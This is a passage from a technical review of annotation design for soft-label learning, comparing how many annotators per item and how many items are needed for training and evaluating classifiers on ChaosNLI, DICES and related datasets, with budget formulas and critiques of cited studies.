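No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of annotators per item when training on safety or toxicity labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares hard and soft labels for hate speech, but always with three annotators per post. In the nearest equivalent, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier on photographs with soft labels from 5, 10, 25 and 50 annotators. Its loss against the full human distribution was 0.586, 0.579, 0.539 and 0.563, respectively. The increase from 25 to 50 annotators is about as large as the variation between seeds when they trained on all annotators' labels, so it is no more reliable than the last step on DICES.

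## What does a plateau, or its absence, say about the set of labels?

In one of Kohli's ChaosNLI runs, entropy correlation stopped improving between five and ten annotators, while on DICES it kept rising over the same range. Kohli suggests that the number of labels may explain the difference. Natural language inference has three labels, so a model has to learn how people divide between the two less popular ones, and a few annotators may not be enough to show that split. DICES has only "safe" and "unsafe", so every dissenting vote goes to the same label.

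The stall in the efficiency curve is probably an accident of particular training runs, and two-label data is no easier to rank by disagreement than data with more labels. The curve's shape is therefore probably not evidence about the label set, or a reason for projects with two labels to plan for fewer annotators.

### What the theory predicts

Theory gives the proposal some support. A top share of 62% fixes the entropy at 0.96 bits with two labels, but with three labels the entropy can be anywhere from 0.96 bits (62/38/0) to 1.34 bits (62/19/19), so a second share also has to be estimated from the annotations. The expected KL error is also half as large with two labels for the same number of annotators, so ten annotators measure a two-label item about as well as 20 measure a three-label item.

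This is a good reason to expect a two-label curve to rise sooner, but it doesn't explain a plateau, because sampling error keeps shrinking smoothly as N grows. If three labels simply take twice as many annotators, the three-label curve between 10 and 20 annotators should look like the two-label curve between 5 and 10, and neither should have a plateau.

The rarer labels should help most in the step from five to ten annotators. On the 62/25/13 item, the chance that nobody in the sample chooses the rarest label falls from 50% to 25%, more than over any other step of Kohli's curve. In Kohli's measurements, the average error in the shares of the less common labels fell from 0.097 with five annotators to 0.069 with ten, about what the square-root rule predicts. A model that stopped improving between five and ten annotators therefore did so even though its training data had become more accurate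 about the rarer labels.

### The stall depends on the model seed

The table shows entropy correlation at the two values of N, with the standard deviation over five draws of annotators for the single-seed runs.

| Run | N = 5 | N = 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI, model seed 42 | 0.595 ± 0.017 | 0.594 ± 0.018 | −0.001 |
| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI, model seed 43 | 0.594 ± 0.027 | 0.619 ± 0.026 | +0.025 |
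| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI, average of five seeds | 0.588 | 0.608 | +0.020 |
| RoBERTa, ChaosNLI, model seed 42 | 0.526 ± 0.038 | 0.520 ± 0.019 | −0.006 |
| DeBERTa, DICES-990 | 0.669 ± 0.041 | 0.715 ± 0.033 | +0.046 |

The runs with seeds 42 and 43 used the same items, the same three labels and the same model, but only the run with seed 42 stalled. The average over five seeds doesn't stall. It gains 0.020 when the number of annotators rises from 5 to 10 and 0.025 from 10 to 20. As a share of the total improvement, the average ChaosNLI curve rises by 12 percentage points between 5 and 10 annotators and the DICES curve by 14, which leaves little difference for the label set to explain.

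Even the difference between the two seeds is uncertain. If we treat the draws as independent, the change from N = 5 to N = 10 has a standard error of about 0.011 for seed 42 and 0.017 for seed 43, so the two changes differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. RoBERTa's small drop could easily be noise, since its standard error is about 0.019. The DICES curve comes from a single model seed, and its steady rise is no more surprising than the one in seed 43.

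Kohli concludes from the per-seed results that the stall is not a fundamental property of the range between five and ten annotators. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the label-set explanation Kohli still offers for the absence of a stall on DICES.

Another of Kohli's experiments counts against the explanation. Kohli tested Dirichlet smoothing with seed 42 and the same draws of annotators. With a third of a vote added per label, entropy correlation rose from 0.600 at N = 5 to 0.617 at N = 10. It also rose with half a vote (0.594 to 0.611) and with a whole vote (0.583 to 0.608). The added votes contain no information about how people divide between the less popular labels, so they should not have removed the stall if a lack of such information had caused it. More likely, the zeros in the raw targets disturbed training, or the stall was chance and a slightly different target was enough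 to change the outcome.

Flat steps also appear where rare labels are an unlikely cause. With seed 43, KL divergence was 0.146 with both three and five annotators, even though Kohli regards it as the measure that depends least on the rarer labels. A curve with only six values of N and a few draws at each will often contain a flat step.

### Are two-label items easier to rank?

The correlations between the entropy of a small sample's answers and the entropy of everyone's answers involve no model, so they avoid the problem of seeds. They were about the same on ChaosNLI and DICES-990. If having two labels made disagreement easier to detect, the correlations should be higher on both DICES-990 and DICES-350, the other two-label dataset, than on ChaosNLI.

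| N | ChaosNLI (three labels, 100 annotators) | DICES-990 (two labels, 58–75 annotators) | DICES-350 (two labels, 104–123 annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Differences in pool size don't explain why DICES has lower correlations than ChaosNLI. The smaller pool in DICES-990 raises its correlations, because twenty annotators make up about 30% of a DICES-990 pool, compared with 20% of a ChaosNLI pool, so the sample overlaps more with the answers it is supposed to predict. DICES-350 is the fairer comparison because its pool is about the same size as ChaosNLI's, and its correlations are lower than ChaosNLI's at every N. With ten annotators, the difference is 0.11, while the standard error from having only 350 conversations is about 0.03.

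Two labels give no advantage here because merging labels reduces the differences between items as well as the noise. With 20 annotators per item, the entropy of the labels for a 62/25/13 item typically varies by about 0.20 bits from sample to sample. Merging the two smaller labels gives 62/38 and reduces the variation to about 0.09 bits, which is the proposal's intended benefit. But the maximum entropy also falls, from 1.58 bits to 1, and two-label entropy hardly changes near an even split. A 65/35 conversation has 0.93 bits and a 50/50 one has 1.00, so a little noise can reverse their order.

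The benefit also depends on how the votes split between labels. With 20 annotators, the measured entropy of an 80/20 item varies by about 0.19 bits, almost as much as that of the three-label item, because a few votes for the smaller label change it a lot. How well a small sample ranks items therefore depends on the whole mix of items, which the number of labels only partly determines.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, also found binary labels harder to work with. In its simulations, a model that should have passed the test did so more often when there were more possible labels, and binary tasks needed more items to compensate. One likely reason is that two people who answer at random agree half the time with two evenly used labels but only a third of the time with three, so each agreement on a binary task is weaker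 evidence.

### A two-label task where the curve is flat

ChaosNLI contains a two-label task, which Kohli left out. In abductive inference, an annotator reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. One story begins "Jimmy grew up very poor" and ends with Jimmy repaying some people for college. The two choices are that a family offered to pay the tuition or that Jimmy took out a loan. The dataset has 1,532 such items with 100 labels each.

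Kadasi and Singh also ran their accuracy experiment on this task, using models first trained on about 170,000 abductive items with one label each. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy when trained on label distributions, and the value of N at which each occurred.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 69.5% (N = 2) | 73.0% (N = 30) |
| XLNet | 64.8% (N = 1) | 68.5% (N = 30) |
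| ALBERT | 66.8% (N = 1) | 69.5% (N = 90) |
| BERT | 58.5% (N = 6) | 61.6% (N = 3) |
| DistilBERT | 58.4% (N = 90) | 61.0% (N = 3) |

BERT and DistilBERT did best with three annotators, but the peak is too small to support Kadasi and Singh's description of this as an extreme case in which minimal annotation gives the best performance. With only about 150 test items, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about four points. That is more than the gap between either model's lowest and highest scores, so the peak could be due to chance.

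A better explanation for the flat curves is that these models learned very little from the labels. Kadasi and Singh measured this with V-information, which compares how well a type of model predicts the labels with and without the text. With two evenly balanced labels, a model that always predicted the correct label with certainty would score one bit, and a model that gained nothing from the text would score zero. RoBERTa and XLNet scored between 0 and 0.25 bits, and the other three models scored about zero. They add in a footnote that models trained with three or fewer labels per item had overfitted, which made their V-information negative. BERT and DistilBERT reached their highest accuracy in that range, so their probabilities there may have been worse than those of a model that ignored the text.

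A model with zero V-information can still often predict the right label. At its best N, ALBERT was more accurate than XLNet but scored about zero. It must often have been right, but assigned enough probability to wrong labels when it erred to cancel the gain from its correct predictions. Its accuracy probably came mostly from the earlier training, with the extra annotators adding little.

The choice of items may also have flattened the curves. Nie and colleagues selected the sentence pairs for disagreement but took the abductive items from the whole of an older development set. If most of those abductive items are clear, one annotator usually gives the same answer as 100, so neither the training labels nor the test labels change much with N.

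Kadasi and Singh measured accuracy, not entropy correlation, so their results can't directly confirm or refute the label-set proposal. They show that a curve can be flat with only two labels. But RoBERTa, which extracted more information from the text, improved up to about 30 annotators on the same items and labels.

### What else can cause a plateau?

A flat curve can mean that a project has enough annotators, or that something else prevents the model from benefiting from more. The curve looks the same in both cases, so finding the cause requires a separate check.

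| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The sampled labels already match the full pool | Compare sampled shares and entropies with the pool's at each N |
| The model or the number of items limits the score | Train a stronger model or add items, and see whether the flat stretch moves to a better score |
| Chance differences between runs | Add model seeds, draws of annotators and values of N |
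| Too few annotators behind the reference distribution | Score the same models against part of the reference and see how much the results change |
| Rare labels that small samples miss | Measure the error for each label, and score items with only two labels in use separately |
| The model isn't learning from the text | Compare it with a model that never sees the text |

Kohli's main ChaosNLI curve probably flattens because of the limits of the model and the number of items. The six average KL scores lie on a straight line, to within rounding, when plotted against 1/√N. The line reaches about 0.131 for an unlimited number of annotators, compared with 0.135 for 100. If it holds beyond the data, going beyond 100 annotators would remove very little of the remaining error.

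A curve can also look flat while it is still improving. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured polarization by how strongly a second peak stands out in an item's ratings. They repeatedly sampled annotators and recorded how much polarization varied between samples. The variation fell quickly at first and only slowly after 20 annotators, and some remained even with the largest samples. They conclude that 20 annotators are enough and that reliability has a ceiling, which they attribute to noise inherent in the data.

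Ordinary sampling error would produce much the same pattern. If the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, it falls to 39% of its initial size between 3 and 20 annotators and to 21% by 70. Going from 20 to 70 therefore cuts the remaining variation almost in half, although on a plot nearly all the progress seems to come before 20. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also sampled with replacement, so some variation would remain at any sample size, even without unusual noise in the data. Plotting the variation against 1/√N would help separate the two explanations. A line that heads for zero would mean there is no ceiling, while one that levels off above zero would support a ceiling. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that only the two DICES datasets had enough annotators per item for this part of their analysis.

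### An experiment that would isolate the number of labels

DICES and ChaosNLI differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the number of labels. A cleaner test would merge two of the ChaosNLI labels, such as neutral and contradiction, and keep the items, annotator draws, model seeds and training settings the same. It should include values of N between 5 and 10, where the stall is supposed to occur.

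However, merging two labels also changes which items are contested. A pair that splits 0/50/50 between entailment, neutral and contradiction is highly contested, but once neutral and contradiction are merged, everyone agrees that it isn't entailment. The merged task therefore ranks items by disagreement differently, and the new ranking may be easier or harder to learn. Repeating the experiment with each of the three possible mergers would show how much this matters.

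Scoring the ordinary three-label model on the merged task, by adding its probabilities for neutral and contradiction, would also help identify what causes the stall. If the stall disappears from these scores, the cause is the measure, but if it disappears only when the model also trains on merged labels, the cause is the training targets.

The experiment would need about eight model seeds for each label set to reliably detect a difference of 0.02 in the gain from five to ten annotators, judging by the spread between Kohli's five seeds. Using the same seeds for both label sets might reduce this number.

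A simpler check could use Kohli's existing runs. Some ChaosNLI pairs are already effectively two-label items, such as the parachute pair, whose annotations split evenly between entailment and neutral. If rare labels cause the stall, it should be absent or weaker on these pairs and stronger on pairs where annotators used all three labels.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) merged labels while keeping the items fixed, though it didn't vary N. It compared models trained on the full distribution of ratings with a baseline trained only on a two-way split, using ratings of offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity on scales of three, three and five levels. The rank correlations between the spread of the predicted ratings and the spread of the actual ones were 0.372, 0.445 and 0.298 for models trained on the full distribution with KL divergence,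 and 0.344, 0.435 and 0.290 for the baseline. So merging labels didn't help, and seems to have lost a little information. The baseline was at a disadvantage, though, because a two-way split leaves out some of the spread it had to predict.

### Ordered labels and large label sets

On an ordered scale, such as toxicity from 0 to 4, the number of labels should matter less if the measure takes the order into account. Entropy ignores the order, so it is one bit whether annotators split evenly between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 4. The variance of the ratings is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second. Zhang and Çöltekin measure disagreement by this variance and divide by N − 1 instead of N, which makes the estimate right on average with two or more annotators, whereas sample entropy is too low on average. Adding finer steps to the scale also doesn't add many new quantities to estimate, because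 the mean and variance still summarise much of the distribution.

Training can also use the order of the labels. Zhang and Çöltekin tried a loss called the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the misplaced share of a prediction by the number of steps it would have to move along the scale. If people split 20/60/20/0/0, a prediction of 20/60/0/20/0 puts 20% of the answers one step too far along, for a distance of 0.2, and a prediction of 20/60/0/0/20 puts them two steps too far, for 0.4. KL divergence is the same for both predictions. On the three datasets, the new loss raised the correlation with the true variance only slightly, to 0.393, 0.454 and 0.307. Whether it also reduces the number of annotators needed is unknown.

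Some features of ordered ratings would still take many annotators to detect. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that the standard tests for whether ratings split into two opposed camps become unstable with about five annotators per item, so they devised a simpler index from the shares of ratings at the low end, middle and high end of the scale.

Large sets of unordered labels should need more annotators. With 12 labels, the formula for the expected KL error gives 5.5/N, so it would take 55 annotators to match the accuracy that ten annotators give with three labels. This figure is pessimistic because labels that almost nobody chooses add little error. An item on which people use only three of the 12 labels is about as easy to measure as a three-label item.

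Entropy has a further problem with large label sets. N annotators can choose at most N different labels, so the entropy of their answers can't exceed log₂ N. That limit is 1.58 bits for three annotators and 2.32 for five, while 12 labels allow up to 3.58. In small samples, the limit reduces the differences in entropy among the most contested items, which should delay the rise in entropy correlation.

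The closest evidence is about test data. Pandita and colleagues simulated test sets with different numbers of answers per item (N) and looked for the N that most reliably showed which of two models was better. When they compared the models by accuracy, with 1,000 answers in total, the best N was 1 with two labels, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with 12. One or two people are usually enough to find the more popular of two labels, but it takes many more with 12 labels because the answers are more spread out. For KL divergence, the best N rose less regularly, from 140 to 100, 240, 240 and 460. These numbers are rough, because Pandita and colleagues tested only multiples of 20 above 10 and chose the N with the smallest p-value. Training might need far fewer annotators per item, because a model can combine answers from similar items.

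## With a fixed budget, is it better to label more items or to ask more people about each?

The efficiency curves for language inference and content safety hold the set of items fixed, so going from three annotators per item to ten more than triples the cost. On a fixed budget, adding annotators per item means labeling fewer items. A budget of 10,000 labels could cover 10,000 items once, 1,000 items ten times, or 500 items 20 times.

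Suppose that in half of all conversations, 20% of people would call the reply unsafe, and in the other half, 80% would. For each split of the budget, the table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when estimating the average share of people who would say "unsafe" across all conversations and the share for a single conversation.

| Split of 10,000 labels | Error in the average | Error for one conversation |
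|---|---|---|
| 10,000 items, N = 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 1,000 items, N = 10 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 500 items, N = 20 | 1.4 | 9 |

The error in the average follows from the variance formula (B + W/N)/n, where n is the number of items, B the variance between items and W the variance between annotators of the same item. With a fixed total of T labels, n equals T/N, and the variance becomes

(N × B + W) / T

In this case B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. With a fixed budget, the variance of an estimated average grows with N, the number of labels per item, so one label per item is best. Estimating the share for a single conversation, however, requires many labels on that conversation.

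This assumes that new items are free, but often they aren't. In language inference someone has to write the sentences, and in DICES someone had to talk to the chatbot. If a new item costs as much as c labels, the variance is lowest with N = √(cW/B) annotators per item. Here that is about four when an item costs as much as ten labels, and about 13 when it costs as much as 100.

A model may not need an accurate label distribution for any one training item, because it can learn from many similar items and the noise in their labels averages out. Testing, however, compares predictions with labels item by item, and having few labels per item badly distorts some measures.

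### Swapping single labels for densely labelled pairs

In theory, it should be better to label more training items with one vote each. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh showed that training on one random vote per item has the same expected loss as training on the full distribution, and spreading the votes over more items makes the training data more varied. This argument holds if items are free, the votes are random draws from the people whose answers the model should predict, and the model doesn't memorise the votes.

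Two papers from 2021 seem to show the opposite. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained RoBERTa on single-label pairs from the SNLI and MNLI training sets. They then replaced 5,000 of those pairs with 500 ChaosNLI pairs that had ten labels each, which kept the total number of labels the same. The model trained on the single-label pairs first and the ten-label pairs last. The table gives its KL divergence on 500 other ChaosNLI pairs from each source.

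| Total labels | SNLI, single labels only | SNLI, with 500 × 10 | MNLI, single labels only | MNLI, with 500 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.548 | 0.211 | 0.799 | 0.180 |
| 150,000 | 0.548 | 0.227 | 0.572 | 0.216 |
| 15,000 | 0.569 | 0.285 | 0.686 | 0.258 |
| 6,000 | 0.556 | 0.496 | 0.753 | 0.414 |

(The 0.572 may be a misprint. The earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 0.753 for a model with the same accuracy and the same Jensen–Shannon distance.)

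The improvement is large for such a small change in the data. It is smallest with 6,000 labels, where the swap leaves only 1,000 single-label pairs and the model trains on 1,500 different pairs instead of 6,000. The earlier paper swapped 10,000 single labels for 1,000 pairs with ten labels each. With a small budget of 15,000 labels, this lowered agreement with the original SNLI majority labels from 66.8% to 62.4%, although agreement with the new majority labels from 100 annotators rose slightly.

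### Was it the extra labels or the kind of item?

In the earlier paper, temperature scaling alone achieved about 77% of the swap's reduction in KL divergence on both the SNLI and MNLI pairs. On the SNLI pairs, temperature scaling lowered KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281, while the swap lowered it to 0.203.

The remaining 23% has at least two possible causes, because the swap changed the kind of item as well as the number of labels. The densely labelled pairs came from ChaosNLI, like the test pairs. Nie and colleagues chose all of these pairs for low agreement, and the same pool of annotators labelled them under the same instructions. The single labels were produced differently. Gruber and colleagues describe how one person wrote an entailing, a neutral and a contradicting hypothesis for each SNLI premise, and other people later labelled some of the pairs. A single label in the training set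 is therefore usually the one the writer intended, rather than a random draw from readers' judgements.

The accuracy results suggest that the kind of item mattered. After the swap in the full-data setting, the model's agreement with the new majority labels on the MNLI pairs rose from 60.4% to 69.1%, while its agreement with the original ones fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. Its predictions had moved closer to the ChaosNLI annotators' labels in particular. Soft labels alone are unlikely to have caused this shift, since Kohli found almost no difference in accuracy between hard and soft labels on the same ChaosNLI pairs.

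Training order also mattered. With the same 150,000 labels, training on the 500 densely labelled pairs last, instead of shuffling them in with the single-label pairs, lowered the KL divergence from 0.355 to 0.227 on SNLI and from 0.370 to 0.216 on MNLI. Putting these pairs last gives them more influence on the model, which helps most when the test pairs resemble them.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes when they trained one model on 1,000 pairs with one label each and another on 500 pairs with two labels each. KL divergence on the SNLI pairs was 0.467 with one label per pair and 0.453 with two. This 0.014 difference is within the variation they report between training runs, which was up to 0.02. If the single labels again came from the SNLI training set, as in their main experiments, even this comparison mixes two kinds of item.

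Comparing the models on unfamiliar items would also help, but the paper reports only part of that comparison. Models trained on 6,000 SNLI labels, including those for the 500 dense pairs, had a KL divergence of 0.48 to 0.49 on the MNLI pairs. The paper doesn't report the same test for a model trained only on single SNLI labels, so we can't tell whether the dense labels helped.

They found that 5, 10 and 20 labels per dense pair worked equally well, with a KL divergence of 0.22 each time, but the published counts can't all be right. One row lists 5,000 pairs with five labels each, when ChaosNLI had only about 1,000 SNLI pairs left for training. If that row really had 1,000 pairs, five labels on each did as well as ten.

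A rough comparison between studies favours labelling more items. Kohli's RoBERTa model reached a KL divergence of 0.174 with three labels on each of 2,179 pairs, or 6,537 labels. Chen and colleagues reached only about 0.20 with 100 labels on each of 341 pairs, or 34,100 labels. The test pairs and training settings differed, but those differences probably don't explain why the model with about five times as many labels did worse. A cleaner experiment would take all its training pairs from ChaosNLI and compare, for example, 1,000 pairs with one random vote each against 100 pairs with ten. Kohli's curve can't replace that experiment because every point on it uses 2,179 pairs.

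Zhang and colleagues also tried a task in which several labels can be right at once, choosing types for a named thing from a list of over 10,000. With 500 labels in total, giving 200 of the examples two labels each raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 15.4 to about 16.8. The model learns from the second label which types go together, such as "musician" and "artist", a benefit that doesn't depend on annotators disagreeing.

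### When relabelling helps training

The case for relabelling is stronger when each item has one right answer and annotators often miss it. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable than collecting new ones, because the classifier got worse when too many of its labels were wrong. They had first encountered the problem in poker, where the result of a single deal is a noisy signal of which of two hands is stronger.

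Other results are mixed. Dorner and Hardt note in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that some decision-tree learners did better with many labels per example when the labels were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman found in 2021 that language models did better with more examples when the noise was realistic. Lin and co-authors found that the better choice depended on the task and the learning algorithm's settings. The goal in these studies was to predict a single correct label, so they are weak evidence about label distributions, where a minority vote may be information rather than error.

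Gruber and colleagues firmly favor more labels per item, but they did not train a classifier. They fitted a statistical model to the votes on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI without using the sentences. The model assumes that every sentence pair has a hidden true class and that each class has a typical split of votes, and it estimates both. It puts the boundary between neutral and contradiction near 70% neutral and 30% contradiction, so a pair with a 60/40 split counts as a contradiction.

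To see how many labels this takes, they drew 50 random samples of each size and checked how much the boundaries moved. With 1,000 pairs and five labels each, the boundaries varied widely. With the same 5,000 labels spread over 50 pairs, at 100 labels each, the boundaries still varied but averaged close to those from the full data. They were clearly steadier with 100 pairs and 100 labels each. With 1,000 pairs, they became fairly steady at 25 labels each.

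This result is expected because the method doesn't use the text of the items. It has to group pairs using the votes alone, and one vote per pair would show only the overall share of each label. A classifier can group pairs by their wording, so it doesn't depend on repeated votes in this way. The result matters for projects that study how people disagree, but it is a poor guide to training.

### Simulating test sets of different shapes

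For test data, the most detailed evidence comes from simulations that check whether a test set can be used to distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. Pandita and colleagues fitted their simulations to five sets of ratings: one of toxic comments, DICES-350, D3code (offensive texts rated by people in 21 countries), and two from different questions about tweets on work.

Each simulated item has a true label distribution, and the simulation draws N human answers from it. Model A's N answers come from the same distribution, so A is as good as a model can be. Model B's N answers come from a mixture of the true distribution and a random one, with the random part making up 30% in the main results. The simulation scores both models against the human answers, then repeats the scoring with the two models' answers mixed together to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the test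 set is good enough, A's lead should be larger than chance would produce at least 95% of the time.

The table gives the smallest tested total of labels that met this standard, and the best N at that total.

| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (2 labels) | 2,500, N = 1 | 1,000, N = 120 | 1,000, N = 200 |
| DICES-350 (3 labels) | 1,000, N = 1 | 500, N = 80 | 1,000, N = 300 |
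| D3code (2 labels) | 2,500, N = 2 | 1,000, N = 140 | 1,000, N = 100 |
| Work tweets, point of view (5 labels) | 250, N = 1 | 250, N = 40 | 250, N = 1 |
| Work tweets, job changes (12 labels) | 500, N = 100 | 250, N = 240 | 500, N = 500 |

For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the designs that needed the fewest labels nearly always had more than ten annotators per item. The exception was accuracy, for which one or two annotators per item worked best in four of the five datasets. Many annotators worked best only for the task with 12 possible labels.

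These values of N are too extreme to copy. With a total of 500 labels, 80 annotators per item leaves a test set of about six conversations, and 500 per item leaves a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B has the same share of noise on every item. Real models are more accurate on some kinds of items than others. A chatbot monitor might judge insults well and medical advice badly, and six conversations might include no medical advice.

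The best N also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval around the difference in scores, total variation did best with between one and eight annotators per item. For DICES-350, the best number of annotators is 80 by one criterion and seven by the other. These numbers are all less trustworthy than the general result that measures of the whole distribution benefit more from extra annotators than accuracy does.

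Homan and colleagues ran similar simulations for ratings on a numerical scale and found that even five to ten responses per item were often too few. When they compared models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 annotators per item. This total of 25,000 labels isn't comparable with the 1,000 above, because the simulations use different kinds of rating and make the worse model worse in different ways. Models that are closer in quality take more labels to tell apart.

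They also explain why one measure can benefit more from extra items than from extra annotators, even when it uses the same ratings as another measure. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If new annotators change A's error to 0.11, the mean absolute error changes, but A still has the lower error. A measure that only counts the items on which each model has the lower error is therefore less sensitive to noise within items, and in their simulations it improved more with extra items than with extra annotators.

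### When the same people label many items

Both sets of simulations treat every answer as coming from a new person, which leaves out the habits that annotators bring to every item they label. If the same N people label all n items, the variance of a test score is roughly

B/n + A/N + E/(nN)

where A is the variance between annotators' habits and E is what remains. More items reduce the terms with B and E but leave A/N untouched.

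Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. For DICES-350, the best N by mean absolute error rose from 40 with new annotators for every conversation to 100 with one group for all of them. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the best N rose from 9 with annotators chosen separately for each comment to 20 with the same group for a whole batch, and the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

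The evidence for a change in the best N is weaker than the evidence for a change in the number of labels needed. The study tested every N up to 10 and then only multiples of 20, up to 100, so 9 and 20 are two steps apart. With a smaller difference between the models, the best N moved only from 80 to 100 and from 8 to 10. When models were compared by accuracy, the best N stayed at 40 for DICES-350 and 1 for toxic comments, but the number of labels needed for toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500.

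The design also ties the number of annotators per item to the total number of annotators. Because one group labels everything, adding people means collecting more labels per item. A real project could instead have 100 people label ten different items each, which would average out individual habits with only one label per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, also do not separate these two numbers when they compare 1,000 people who each try one meal at a restaurant with 20 people who all try the same 50 meals. The first group learns less about any one dish but represents far more customers.

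### Why single labels can pick the better classifier

Dorner and Hardt prove a result that seems to contradict most of these simulations. They consider a test set with two possible labels, where the correct label is the one most people would choose, and each annotator gives it with probability q above one half. Researchers with a fixed budget of labels want to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. They can collect an odd number N of labels per item and take a majority vote, or label more items once each. If the budget is large enough, N = 1 gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

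Taking a majority vote on each item uses up the budget faster than it improves the labels. Suppose the classifiers' accuracies differ by ε and each annotator is right with probability q. Wrong test labels then shrink the expected gap between the classifiers' scores to (2q − 1)ε, which is 0.5ε when q = 0.75. A majority vote among three people is right 84% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.69ε, an improvement of 38%. But the same budget now covers only a third as many test items, so the random error in the gap grows by 73% (a factor of √3). A three-person vote can never improve the gap by more than 50%, so it is always better to label three times as many items once each.

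For example, suppose two classifiers are right 80% and 85% of the time and make errors independently. With a budget of 1,500 labels and q = 0.75, a normal approximation gives about a 96% chance of picking the better one from 1,500 items with one label each. The chance is about 92% with 500 items and three labels each, and about 80% with 100 items and 15 labels each.

This comparison of gaps and errors is only an approximation. The full proof uses a theorem about how fast the probability of a rare outcome shrinks as the sample grows, so it applies only to large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any budget, and they found no exception among billions of combinations they checked by computer.

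The theorem has exceptions when new items are expensive or when a project needs to know a classifier's exact accuracy, since wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect classifier. Single labels can also fail if their errors favour the worse classifier, which could happen if it had trained on part of the test set and learned the errors. Adding items would then only increase confidence in the wrong result, while voting among several annotators could correct it. The question is still open for tasks with more than two possible labels.

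### Which measures work with single labels?

The theorem agrees with the table of simulated test sets where they overlap, since accuracy with two labels did best in the table with one or two annotators per item. The theorem doesn't cover the other measures, which compare a model with the whole distribution. Some of those measures also work with single labels, so evaluating a model on distributions doesn't always require more annotators per item.

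KL divergence is one of them, if each model outputs probabilities. Let p be model A's prediction for an item, r model B's, and ĥ the observed human shares. Subtracting one score from the other gives

KL(ĥ ‖ p) − KL(ĥ ‖ r) = ĥ₁ ln(r₁/p₁) + … + ĥ_K ln(r_K/p_K)

The part that depends only on the human answers has cancelled. The remainder is linear in the observed shares, so it is correct on average even when ĥ is a single vote. Its variance over a test set has the form (N × B + W)/T, which is lowest at N = 1. The same is true of the squared error between predicted and observed shares.

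The simulations favoured hundreds of annotators for KL divergence because they estimated each model's distribution from N sampled answers instead of using its probabilities directly. A small N therefore also blurred the predictions, and any label that a model happened not to choose was given a probability of zero. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover models with soft labels. Sampling N answers makes sense for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, but a classifier such as Kohli's outputs exact probabilities. This sampling also helps explain why the resampling study found a best N of 40 for accuracy on DICES-350. A larger N there changes the models' majority answers as well as the human ones, while Dorner and Hardt compare classifiers with fixed answers.

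Measuring absolute error, and therefore total variation, requires several annotators per item. Suppose that 62% of people would call a reply unsafe. Model A predicts exactly 62%, and model B predicts 100%. Against single votes, which are always 0% or 100%, A's average error is 0.47 and B's is 0.38, so the overconfident model scores better. Labeling more items doesn't correct this, because the error is in the expected score. With ten annotators per item, A's average error falls to 0.12 and B's stays at 0.38.

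Entropy correlation needs more than one label per item, because a single label always has zero entropy. But a few annotators per item may be enough to compare two models, because noise in the human entropies lowers both models' correlations by the same factor. In the earlier illustration, that factor was 0.63 with three annotators and 0.9 with 20. On those assumptions, 1,000 labels would distinguish two models better if spread over 333 items with three labels each than over 50 items with 20 each, although with three labels both models' correlations would look much too low.

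Reporting how close a model comes to human answers is harder than comparing two models. With three labels and ten annotators per item, sampling noise adds about 0.1 to every KL score. Kohli's best model scored 0.135 against 100 annotators, so with ten it would appear almost twice as far from the human distribution. A project can subtract the expected noise, but the result then depends on the correction being accurate.

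Dorner and Hardt advise first collecting several labels on a small sample of items, to find out where people disagree and whether the instructions or the choice of annotators should change. Once the instructions and annotators are settled, they would spend the rest of the budget on new items with one label each.

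## Can better use of labels, or labels from language models, replace annotators?

In the budget comparisons above, a project buys ordinary votes and trains on each label's unadjusted share of them. It could also process the votes differently, ask each annotator for more than a vote, send extra annotators only to some items, or take labels from language models. The cheapest change, adding a fraction of a vote to every label, can save many annotators when the measure is KL divergence, but it helps much less with entropy correlation. Language models help when there are very few human votes, but even a large panel of them matches only two to four human annotators per item.

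### Adding a small count to every label

Three annotators who agree give the counts 3/0/0, and the plain soft label is 100/0/0. Dirichlet smoothing assumes that the other labels might have received votes if more people had answered. If c of the N annotators chose a label, its share of the target becomes

(c + β) / (N + Kβ)

where β is the count added to each of the K labels. With β = 1/3, the counts 3/0/0 give 3.33/4, 0.33/4 and 0.33/4, or about 83/8/8. The counts 2/1/0 give 58/33/8, so the two items still have different targets. Label smoothing would treat them alike, because both have the same majority label.

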